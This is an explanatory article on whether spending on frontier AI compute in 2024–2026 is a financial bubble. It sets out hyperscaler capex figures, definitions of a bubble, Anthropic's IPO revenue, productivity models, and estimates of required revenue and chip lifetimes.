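# Is investment in frontier AI compute a bubble, and can a bubble last when it has to end?

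## What is being spent on AI compute, and what would make it a bubble

AI compute is the stock of chips, data centres and electricity supply that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Since 2023, spending on it has grown into one of the largest investment programmes on record. A handful of American technology companies do most of the spending, and economists disagree about whether income from AI will cover the cost. Those who doubt it often call the spending a bubble. Most economists use that word more narrowly, to mean a price above what an asset will earn for its owner, paid by buyers who count on selling to somebody else. Bubbles of this kind are an old theoretical puzzle, because if everyone knows that trading must stop by a certain date, nobody should want to hold the overpriced asset on that date, and it is hard to see why anyone would overpay for it earlier.

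### From chip makers to customers

Nvidia sells graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors on which most large AI models run, and Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Amazon design their own chips. The main buyers are the hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centres: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Smaller specialists called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, also buy chips. Hyperscalers and neoclouds rent computing power to developers, the companies that train frontier AI models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic then sell businesses and households access to their models. Some companies do more than one of these things. Alphabet, for example, designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells access to them.

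Most of the money goes on hardware. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a single 200-megawatt training campus, which draws about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, at $8.2 billion. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of that, or roughly two thirds, the building for $2.2 billion, and the substations and grid connection for $0.4 billion. At Microsoft, about 75 percent of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-lived assets, chiefly chips, up from half the year before, according to the Chinese newswire report *微软，业绩全面超预期* (财联社, 2026).

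Long contracts bind the companies that supply and use computing power. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses it, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). The company that uses a data centre does not have to own it. Meta was the sole owner of Hyperion, a project of about 2 gigawatts and $30 billion, before selling 80 percent of the equity.

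A bubble needs something that people can buy to resell, so it matters which claims on this chain can change hands. Shares in Nvidia, the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave trade on public exchanges. Shares in private developers are harder to sell, although Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 in order to list. Public investors already own parts of private companies indirectly through Alphabet, which holds stakes in firms including Anthropic and SpaceX. Alphabet booked a gain of about $99 billion on such holdings in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $8.7 billion in the third, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). Debt is another type of claim, and includes company bonds, loans from private investment funds, and securities that package data centre rents. The chips themselves can also be resold, and lenders have begun to accept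 them as collateral. Van Nieuwerburgh compares this with aircraft leasing but notes that chips go out of date much sooner than planes.

### How much the companies spend

The usual measure of spending on AI compute is capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects the figures for the five hyperscalers from the companies' regulatory filings and forecasts. The table shows these figures, which date from June 2026, beside four of the companies' forecasts as of the end of October, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles.

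| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, forecast in October | 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 (without Oracle) | 1,090 |

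Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023 and then rose sharply. With Oracle's $65 billion added back, the October statements imply about $785 billion to $805 billion for 2026, somewhat above the June forecast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year before, and must spend roughly as much again in the fourth to reach their own targets. Alphabet is furthest from its target. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that it must spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, after a record $51.4 billion in the third. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but it blamed late delivery of capacity by other companies and said that demand still exceeded supply.

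The table's 2027 figures are less certain because no company has issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated them from signed contracts, leases that have not yet begun, and recent growth. The October earnings calls are consistent with the estimates but don't confirm them. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars, compared with $985 billion for the same four in the table.

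Other totals differ from the five-firm series, partly because they cover different companies. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cites Melissa Otto of S&P Global for technology infrastructure spending of $404 billion in 2025, $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. The five-firm series leaves out the neoclouds and xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX now owns. Wachter and Wachter put xAI's 2026 spending at about $40 billion. A hyperscaler that rents from a neocloud such as CoreWeave books the rent as a running cost, so adding CoreWeave's capex would not count the same chips twice.

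Accounting is the other reason, since American accounting rules do not define "capital expenditure" and each company decides what to count. The table puts Amazon's 2025 spending at $132 billion, but *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) puts it at $128 billion. The smaller figure subtracts what Amazon received from equipment sales and incentives. Leases make a much bigger difference. Microsoft's cash-flow statement for July to September 2025 shows $19.4 billion of spending on property and equipment, but the growth rate it reported a year later implies about $35 billion for the same months, including finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat almost as purchases. Meta's partly owned projects in Louisiana and Texas instead lower its reported spending, because Meta will put up only 20 percent of an expected $41 billion and pay for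 the rest as rent from 2028 and 2029. Oracle's figure omits chips that customers buy themselves and install in its buildings. Wachter and Wachter estimate that, at the peak of construction, the true amount of equipment could be 1.3 to 2 times what Oracle reports.

Mismatched reporting periods also distort the growth rate. Microsoft's entry for 2025 covers the twelve months to June 2025, while its entry for 2026 covers the calendar year. Neither includes the second half of 2025, when Microsoft spent about $49 billion, and Oracle's entries have a similar gap. The rise from $381 billion to $755 billion therefore slightly overstates the growth, though Otto's figures also nearly double.

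Not all of this money is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion covers robots and satellites as well as data centres. Before the boom began, the five companies were already spending about $150 billion a year on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, along with some early AI work. If that spending had held steady, roughly $600 billion of the June forecast for 2026 would be new. That figure is a better guide to the size of the AI boom than the headline total.

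### Comparison with railways and telecoms

The five companies' capex rose from 0.6 percent of American gross domestic product (GDP) in 2022 to 1.2 percent in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter forecast 2.4 percent for 2026. They put the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom at about 1.5 percent, which AI spending would pass in 2026 if their forecast is right.

Van Nieuwerburgh compares averages over whole booms instead of peaks. American railway investment averaged 2.4 percent of GDP between 1865 and 1890, the interstate highways 1.6 percent between 1956 and 1973, electrification 1.1 percent between 1905 and 1925, and telecoms and fibre 0.8 percent between 1996 and 2003. The AI figure for 2026 is also 2.4 percent, but the railway builders averaged that over 25 years and the hyperscalers have reached it for one year. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that AI investment will average 2.8 percent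 of GDP from 2025 to 2032, more than in any of these booms. The projection assumes that 200 gigawatts of new American data centres get built, the upper end of what companies have announced or planned, at the same cost per megawatt as the 200-megawatt campus described above.

Wachter and Wachter's series also overstates the ratios because it divides the companies' worldwide spending by US GDP alone. Even a generous correction would leave AI well above the telecoms average. But spending as a share of GDP can't show whether there is a bubble, because that depends on what the assets will earn.

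### What economists mean by a bubble

The fundamental value of an asset is the expected, discounted value of what it will pay a holder who never resells it. Discounting means that a dollar due next year counts for less than a dollar today, and for less still if it is risky. With a constant discount rate *r* and expected payments *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on in the coming years, the fundamental value is

*f* = *d*₁/(1 + *r*) + *d*₂/(1 + *r*)² + *d*₃/(1 + *r*)³ + …

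and the size of the bubble is the market price minus *f*. Suppose a server will earn its owner $10,000 at the end of each of the next three years and then become scrap. At a discount rate of 10 percent those payments are worth $9,091, $8,264 and $7,513 today, which makes the fundamental value about $24,870. Somebody who pays $30,000 because they expect to sell the server next month for more is paying a bubble price, and the bubble is about $5,130.

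The server also has a finite horizon, which means there is a last date after which nobody can trade it. The horizon is three years for the server and ten years for a ten-year bond. In the formula, all payments after that date are zero. An ordinary Microsoft share has no fixed last date.

Overinvestment is a separate idea: spending more than would give the best return to firms as a whole, or to society. Two railway companies have overinvested if they lay parallel tracks between towns with enough traffic for only one track, whatever their shares cost.

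Not everyone uses "bubble" this way. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (Baumann and Janischewski, 2025) sorted 122 papers by the definition they used. Most relied on some gap between price and fundamental value, but others used only the path of the price. Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber, for example, described a bubble as a long rise in price that then implodes. This definition is easy to apply because prices are public and fundamental values are not. But nobody can apply it until the crash has come, and it also counts fairly priced bets that failed. Ignoring discounting and any reward for risk, $100 is a fair price for a share with a one in ten chance of paying $1,000 and otherwise nothing. Nine times out of ten, the buyer still loses everything. The economist Eugene Fama objected to the phrase "the Internet bubble" on related grounds, because most people at the time expected the internet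 to revolutionise business and companies with a head start to do very well. By the same reasoning, a crash in AI shares would not by itself prove that they had been a bubble, nor would a steady price prove that they had not.

### Three questions with separate answers

Arguments about AI spending often conflate three questions: whether prices exceed expected payoffs, whether firms together invest too much, and whether each firm's choice is rational for that firm. A small invented example shows how they differ.

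Suppose AI services in one town will bring in $150 million after running costs, in present value, and a single data centre costing $60 million could serve every customer. If two firms each build one, they split the customers, so each takes in $75 million and comes out $15 million ahead. A firm that stays out gets nothing, so it is rational for each to build. But together they make $30 million, where a single data centre would have made $90 million. This is overinvestment, because the first data centre could have served all the second one's customers. If each firm has a million shares and no other assets or debts, each share is worth $75 once the data centres are built. If the shares trade at that price, there is no bubble, even though the firms have overinvested.

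In a second town with the same customers and costs, only one firm can get a grid connection. It builds one data centre, which is the right amount. Its million shares are worth $150 each, but traders pay $200 because each expects to resell at $220, so the shares are in a bubble even though nobody has overinvested.

The answer to the third question can change without changing the other two. If the cost of a data centre in the first town rose to $80 million and both firms built one, each would spend $80 million to earn $75 million. A firm that knew its rival was building would therefore be making a mistake if it built too. Its shares could still trade at their fair price of $75, because a fair price reflects what a company's assets will earn, including assets it should never have bought.

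In real markets, overpriced shares can increase investment, because a company can sell new shares on good terms and use the money to build more than it otherwise would. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter of 2026, when its capex set a record. That sale is an example only if Alphabet's shares were priced above their fundamental value, and we cannot tell that from the amount it spent on data centres.

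## The case that expected returns justify the spending

The main argument for spending so much on AI compute is that demand for it is growing very fast. Businesses and households already pay AI developers tens of billions of dollars a year, several times what they paid a year ago, and the companies that rent out computing power have more orders than they can fill. If that growth continues, the data centres could earn back their cost, and future profits could justify today's high share prices.

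### Revenue, orders and shortages

Anthropic offers the best evidence, because it had to publish its accounts before it could list its shares. Its revenue rose about twelvefold in 2025, to $4.6 billion. Its operating loss, the amount by which operating costs exceeded revenue, was more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Its net loss was $42 billion, but *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge.

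Revenue then reached $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion spent on computing power at short notice, which costs much more than power under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

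These figures are booked revenue, which a company has recorded for a period that is over. News reports often give annualised revenue instead, or the run rate, which scales up revenue from a recent short period, such as a month, to a full year. Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May 2026, which SiliconANGLE (2026) converts to $11.75 billion a quarter. By August it was above $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), or about $16.3 billion a quarter. Both quarterly figures were close to what Anthropic booked for those quarters. But over the year to September it booked only about $35 billion, roughly half the August run rate.

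The Free Press Journal cites a forecast that Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be $100 billion to $120 billion. Anthropic had booked $33 billion by the end of September, so it would need another $67 billion in the last three months to reach even the lower figure. The forecast is plausible only as a run rate for the end of the year, which is easy to confuse with revenue for the full year.

OpenAI's latest reported run rate is over $40 billion, up from $20 billion at the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) warns that OpenAI and Anthropic may not calculate the figure in the same way. A run rate can also fall quickly. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), customers who pay by usage supplied 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of them have made no long-term commitment.

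Cloud companies have longer contracts. In early 2026, their backlogs of signed contracts for services not yet delivered stood at $460 billion for Google Cloud, $627 billion for Microsoft and $553 billion for Oracle, according to filings that Wachter and Wachter collected. These total $1.64 trillion, about two thirds of what the five hyperscalers are likely to spend between 2024 and 2027. However, Microsoft's figure includes ordinary business software and cloud services, and AI developers placed many of the largest orders. Anthropic alone has committed about $121 billion to Google Cloud. Developers can pay for these orders only if their own sales keep growing or investors keep funding them, so the backlogs are not separate evidence from the developers' revenue.

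According to the news agency Xinhua, Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, with about 93 percent from data centres, and its net income was $65.3 billion. This revenue is also limited as evidence of future returns, because it is other companies' spending on chips. It shows how fast those companies are building, but little about whether anyone will pay to use what they build.

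The shortage of computing power is better evidence, because companies that had already overbuilt would have idle machines. Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would sell it, according to Franzen, and it paid a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter. Microsoft also said in October that demand exceeded supply. A surplus of compute today is therefore unlikely, but nobody yet knows what the market will be like when the data centres now under construction open.

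### What a gigawatt earns

Morgan Stanley has estimated the return on invested capital for three types of business. This return is a year's after-tax operating profit divided by the money a company has invested. The table shows the estimates, which 李 reports in *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*, a Chinese financial news article.

| Business | Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Return on invested capital |
|---|---|---|
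| Developer selling access to models, on rented compute | $40.5 billion | about 25% |
| Hyperscaler renting out GPUs | $23.0 billion | about 31% |
| Developer selling access to models, on its own compute | $30.4 billion | about 46% |

All three are well above the 15 percent that Wachter and Wachter assume investors require from AI. The bank's costs also look realistic. A developer with its own compute makes $17.9 billion a year after tax on each gigawatt, so a 46 percent return implies an investment of about $39 billion, close to the $41 billion per gigawatt for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus. For the return to fall to 15 percent, yearly profit per gigawatt would have to drop by about $12 billion. If costs stayed the same, revenue would have to fall by at least 40 percent.

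It is less clear whether so much new capacity could earn this much. Morgan Stanley expects the four largest hyperscalers to expand from about 36 gigawatts in 2025 to 144 in 2028. If they rented out all 108 new gigawatts at the revenue in the table, customers would have to pay them about $2.5 trillion a year. The bank expects businesses to spend about $812 billion on AI in 2027, so much of the rest would have to come from consumers, advertising or very fast growth in 2028.

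Morgan Stanley also benefits when investors are optimistic about AI. It and Goldman Sachs led the banks that sold Anthropic's shares to the public, according to Rijo's account of the prospectus.

### Why an unlikely success can justify a high price

Anthropic sold those shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That valuation was more than 55 times its booked revenue for the year to September, and about ten times the $190 billion to $200 billion it reportedly projects for 2028 (The Free Press Journal).

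A price like this can still be a fair one. Suppose there is a one in five chance that an AI company comes to do a large share of the world's office work, which would make it worth $8 trillion today. Otherwise it becomes an ordinary software company worth $500 billion. Ignoring any reward for risk, its fundamental value is

0.2 × $8 trillion + 0.8 × $0.5 trillion = $2 trillion.

Four times out of five, a buyer at that price still loses three quarters of their money. The fair price also changes a lot when opinions about the chance of success shift. If bad news lowers that chance from one in five to one in ten, the company's fair price falls by more than a third, to $1.25 trillion, even though the earlier price was not inflated by a bubble.

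The economists Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi applied similar reasoning to the internet boom. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), they argued that uncertainty about a company's future growth raises its fundamental value, because growth above expectations adds more value than an equal shortfall takes away. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a share that will pay $1 next year, with payments growing 5 percent a year forever after that, is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05) = $20. If growth is equally likely to be 2 percent or 8 percent, the share is worth $12.50 or $50, an average of $31.25. Expected growth is still 5 percent, but the share is worth 56 percent more. Pastor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty would justify the prices of technology shares at their peak, and concluded that the amount was high but plausible.

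Their later paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), explains why such prices might rise and then collapse even if investors make no mistakes. While a new technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, and investors can limit their risk by owning many different shares, so they ask for little extra return. Once the whole economy looks likely to adopt the technology, its success or failure affects almost everybody's income, and owning other shares no longer gives much protection. Investors then discount its future profits at a higher rate, which can push share prices down even though the technology is succeeding. The rise and fall look like a bubble in hindsight, but nobody could have predicted the fall, because nobody knew beforehand whether the economy would adopt the technology. Pastor and Veronesi found patterns that fit this account in American railway shares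 between 1830 and 1861 and technology shares between 1992 and 2005.

None of this shows that AI shares are fairly priced, because some combination of odds and payoffs will justify almost any price. In the example above, $2 trillion is fair if the chance of success is one in five, but 60 percent too high if the chance is one in ten. Nobody can measure the chance precisely enough to tell which is right.

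### What the spending implies about productivity

Morgan Stanley estimated returns directly. Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction: they start from what the hyperscalers are investing and calculate how productive AI must be for that investment to make sense. They treat the five companies as a single AI sector whose yearly output *Y* depends on its capital *K*, meaning chips and buildings, and its productivity *z*:

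*Y* = *z*^(1−α) × *K*^α

In the model, α is one third, so doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, while doubling both capital and productivity doubles output. Each extra dollar of capital therefore earns less than the one before, and firms should keep investing until the last dollar earns only what it costs. In the model, that cost is 40 cents a year, a 15 percent return for investors (*r*) plus 25 percent for wear and obsolescence (δ), equivalent to a useful life of four years.

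Productivity may also jump. Suppose there is a probability *p* that it will be *J* times as high next year. Firms have to order equipment before they know whether this will happen, and the best amount of capital for them to hold is

*K* = *z* × [αΩ/(*r* + δ)]^(1/(1−α)), where Ω = 1 − *p* + *p* × *J*^(1−α).

The best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so a sector that becomes three times as productive should have three times as much capital. It also rises with the chance of another jump in productivity. If that jump would multiply productivity by 2.7, a 50 percent chance of it would justify holding 78 percent more capital than if there were no chance. Firms can therefore have good reason to build data centres in anticipation of advances, even if those advances may never come.

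Wachter and Wachter then put in the spending figures. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If that just replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out each year, they owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital. If the forecasts hold, they will spend another $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. The calculation assumes that productivity jumped once, just before 2024, and that firms expanded to the right size within a year and afterwards only replaced what wore out. It also sets the chance of further jumps in these years at roughly zero. Capital must then have grown by the same factor *J* as productivity, and in billions of dollars

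155 + 620 × (*J* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × *J* = 2,452.

The first term is the spending to replace old equipment in 2024, the second is the spending on the expansion, and the third is the spending to replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. The solution is *J* ≈ 2.69, so the spending makes sense if the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive as before.

The required return does not affect this result, because it is the same before and after the jump and cancels out. The timing of the spending does affect it. Spending has risen every year instead of surging at the start, and Wachter and Wachter estimate in their slides for the paper that moving the expansion to the end of the period would raise *J* to between 3.4 and 5.0. If the equipment lasts longer than four years on average, *J* could be as low as 2.2.

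### From productivity to economic growth

A 2.7-fold jump in one sector has a much smaller effect on the whole economy, because the AI sector produced only about 3 percent of American output before the boom. Wachter and Wachter also allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50 percent chance, which gives three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | Extra GDP from AI | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
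|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

Even the moderate scenario is far above some other forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who added up the tasks that AI could perform, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percent over ten years. The moderate scenario would still disappoint many investors, because the hyperscalers would need to spend only $441 billion a year, less than half their estimated spending for 2027.

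Wachter and Wachter's highest estimate of extra growth by 2030, for their singularity scenario, is 58 percentage points in the abstract and about 40 in the introduction. The 58 points apply once firms have built all the capital they want. Wachter and Wachter don't explain the lower figure, but elsewhere in the paper they assume that each year firms close only a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want. Under that assumption, output in 2030 is about 40 percent higher and the rest of the gain comes later, so 40 is the better figure for growth by 2030.

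The probabilities are much less certain than the arithmetic. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent, the odds of a coin toss, to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, and did not estimate it from data. The choice matters a lot because the probability-weighted average of the three scenarios is about 26 percent extra GDP, and more than half of that comes from the singularity scenario.

### The assumption that firms invest correctly

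The main objection to this method is that it assumes firms are investing the right amount, which critics dispute. Wachter and Wachter infer high productivity from high investment, so overspending would make AI appear more productive. If the same companies had spent twice as much by mistake, the formula would give a jump of about 4.9 times instead of 2.7.

Wachter and Wachter accept this in the paper. Their calculation shows how large a jump managers believe has happened, and managers can be wrong together, as they were when telecoms companies laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Firms might also overspend because each hopes to win customers from the others. For these reasons, Wachter and Wachter's slides describe 2.7 as an upper bound on the true gain. A commentary in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* similarly treats the investment figures as good evidence of what AI firms believe,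 but notes that the growth estimates depend on many further assumptions.

Jessica Wachter defended the approach when a listener raised the objection on a conference call in June 2026 (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment*, 2026). She agreed that rational investment was "our a priori assumption" but called it reasonable. America's largest companies have mostly invested well over the past 20 years, she said, and companies that invest badly tend to shrink or go bankrupt. She also thought a gain of 2.7 times was within the range of experience. Individual listed companies have tripled their productivity before, though many large ones rarely do so together, and AI already speeds up some software tasks by far more than that. She added that people who remember the fibre boom should not forget that firms can also invest too little.

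The companies' record is weaker evidence than it seems because it leaves out firms that bet just as confidently and lost. Today's largest companies are large partly because their earlier bets paid off. None of the five had faced a decision on this scale before. Faster work on particular tasks also doesn't guarantee higher profits, because competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers.

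The figure of 2.7 is more useful as a test for the industry. On the call, Jessica Wachter said that the spending would be justified if the companies' productivity reached 2.7 times its earlier level by 2030, and that their earnings would have to rise by roughly as much. In the slides, owners' yearly income from AI capital rises by $440 billion in the moderate scenario, from $240 billion before the boom to $680 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together have about $108 billion of annualised revenue, before costs, on the latest figures. The hyperscalers also earn money from AI through advertising, software and other cloud customers, but developers would still need several more years of rapid growth to supply most of the difference.

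## The case that spending has outrun likely returns

Most of the money buys chips that lose their value within a few years, so the revenue has to come quickly. Critics of the spending mainly argue that it probably won't, even if demand for AI is growing.

### The gap between spending and revenue

Stanford economists Bernstein and Cummings estimate in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026) that six companies, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. The difference of about $920 billion is not a loss, because most of the equipment will be usable for years. Bernstein and Cummings take the spending as given and use the formula for fundamental value to solve for the future revenue whose discounted value would cover it. The companies would need $2.4 trillion over the next six years to break even, and $3.8 trillion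 to match the return on their existing businesses.

Much of that has to come early. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that the companies need $520 billion to $850 billion in the next year alone, about three to four and a half times what they made this year. In *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, Peck (2026) misreads this for Axios as a need to triple or quadruple revenue next year and in every year of the following decade. The multiple applies only to next year. Ten triplings would raise revenue about 59,000-fold, to roughly $10 quadrillion a year, far more than the world economy produces.

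Bernstein and Cummings also describe the six-year requirement as a 13-fold to 45-fold increase in AI revenue, but the lower multiple seems to compare six years of revenue with one. Their estimates imply revenue of about $180 billion this year, and $2.4 trillion is 13 times that. Spread evenly over six years, $2.4 trillion to $3.8 trillion is $400 billion to $630 billion a year, or roughly two to three and a half times the current level. That is a large increase, but AI revenue has recently grown faster than that.

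Future spending is a bigger problem. The six companies are on course to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, and Bernstein and Cummings estimate that this would require $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion of AI revenue over ten years. The lower figure is about what the companies earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

Other analysts have reached similar totals. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, cite a comparison by Callum Williams of *The Economist* in which estimates of the target cluster between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion of yearly AI revenue by 2030. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone doing the calculation starts from much the same spending plans. Bernstein and Cummings also say the target is five to six times current revenue. That implies current revenue of about $500 billion, nearly three times the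 figure implied by their September estimates.

The discrepancy probably comes from what counts as AI revenue. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach found published figures for 2025 ranging from $37 billion for American businesses' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. The gap between spending and revenue can be huge or disappear depending on which figure is used, but the amount the equipment needs to earn is easier to estimate.

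### What a trillion dollars of equipment must earn

An asset that costs *C* and lasts *n* years repays its cost, with a return of *r*, if it brings in the same amount of cash every year equal to

*C* × *r* / [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)].

Suppose companies invest $1 trillion, 60 percent of it in chips that last five years and 40 percent in buildings that last twenty. At a 10 percent cost of capital, and after running costs, the chips must bring in $158 billion a year and the buildings $47 billion, or about $205 billion together. If running costs take half of revenue, customers have to pay about $411 billion a year. The table shows how the answer changes with the life of the chips.

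| Life of the chips | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed each year, at a 50% cash margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $185 billion | $369 billion |
| 5 years | $205 billion | $411 billion |
| 3 years | $288 billion | $577 billion |
| 2 years | $393 billion | $785 billion |
| 1 year | $707 billion | $1,414 billion |

The split between chips and buildings is realistic. Goldman Sachs expects computing equipment to account for $494 billion, or 65 percent, of the $765 billion it forecasts for AI investment in 2026. It also estimates that cumulative AI investment will reach $1.8 trillion by the end of the year. Investment on that scale requires revenue of about $740 billion a year if chips last five years, and just over $1 trillion if they last three. Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualised revenue of about $108 billion.

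A cruder rule gives the total that customers must pay over the equipment's lifetime. In *AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026), the investor David Cahn doubles each year's capex, assuming that equipment should cost no more than half of what final customers pay. Spending of $750 billion in 2026 therefore requires $1.5 trillion of revenue eventually, and all spending since ChatGPT's launch requires about $3 trillion.

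*高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* (赵, 2026) reports a more detailed calculation that Goldman Sachs published in September 2026. It covers $1.73 trillion of spending by the same six companies in 2026 and 2027. To earn a 15 percent return, they would need revenue of $1.42 trillion from this equipment between 2028 and 2030, or about $473 billion a year. They would need $920 billion over those three years just to cover running costs and depreciation, the part of the purchase price that accountants charge to each year. That agrees with the break-even figure of about $300 billion a year from another Goldman analyst, Ryan Hammond, in 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026).

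Goldman's revenue target is well below the illustration's, which would be about $710 billion a year for the same outlay. One reason is that Goldman puts running costs at only $836 million a year per gigawatt, or about 7 percent of revenue. Electricity alone costs about $700 million a year for a gigawatt used continuously at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Goldman's estimate may suit a hyperscaler that rents out machines, but a developer renting them also has to pay researchers and sales staff, so the final customers must pay more than the hyperscaler receives. Goldman also sets its profit target at 15 percent of only half the total outlay, or $863 billion, which is roughly what the equipment would be worth midway through its life. A 15 percent return on the full $1.73 trillion would require about $640 billion a year in revenue.

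Even so, Goldman's numbers leave some room for prices to fall. The companies need $11.6 billion of revenue per gigawatt, about half of what Morgan Stanley expects them to get for renting out GPUs. Goldman also points to a $1.69 trillion backlog of orders at the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which need about $1 trillion of combined revenue in 2028 to 2030. But many of those orders depend on AI developers being able to pay. The calculation leaves out about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments and the $4.14 trillion that Goldman expects the companies to spend from 2028 to 2030.

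These targets have risen. In September 2025 the consultancy Bain forecast that AI companies would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Boom Or Bubble?* (2025). The estimates Bernstein and Cummings cite a year later are 20 to 50 percent higher, though the methods differ.

Goldman's result depends heavily on its assumption that chips last five years. If they last three, yearly depreciation rises from $276 billion to about $438 billion, and the companies need about $1.42 trillion in revenue over three years to break even. The same revenue would give them a 15 percent return if the chips lasted five years.

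### How long chips keep earning

Large technology companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. Kshirsagar argues in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that AI chips are useful for only one to three years, and that the companies are therefore overstating their profits. For example, if Microsoft wrote off $40 billion of hardware over three years, it would record an expense of about $13 billion a year, compared with about $7 billion a year over six.

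Kshirsagar developed the argument with Felix Chen in a draft paper, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), which raises Bain's $800 billion shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion. The increase is plausible if the chips wear out that fast. Bain's figures imply expected revenue of $1.2 trillion against a required $2 trillion, so the shortfall would reach $1.5 trillion if required revenue rose 35 percent, to $2.7 trillion. In the illustration above, cutting the life of the chips from five years to three raises required revenue by 40 percent.

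The evidence for such short lives is mixed. The claim that chips physically fail within one to three years under heavy use rests largely on a statement by an unnamed Google architect. A stronger argument is that chips quickly become obsolete. Nvidia's GB200, introduced in 2024, runs AI models four to five times as fast as the H100, introduced two years earlier. By the draft's estimate, producing the same output on an H100 costs about five times as much.

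An old chip is still worth running, however, as long as its rent exceeds its running costs, because its owner has already paid for it. On Goldman's figures, a data centre would still cover its running costs if rents fell by 90 percent from the level that gives a 15 percent return. This suggests that chips will have long working lives unless electricity is scarce. A company that can't get another grid connection may scrap chips that still make money, because new ones would make much more from the same power.

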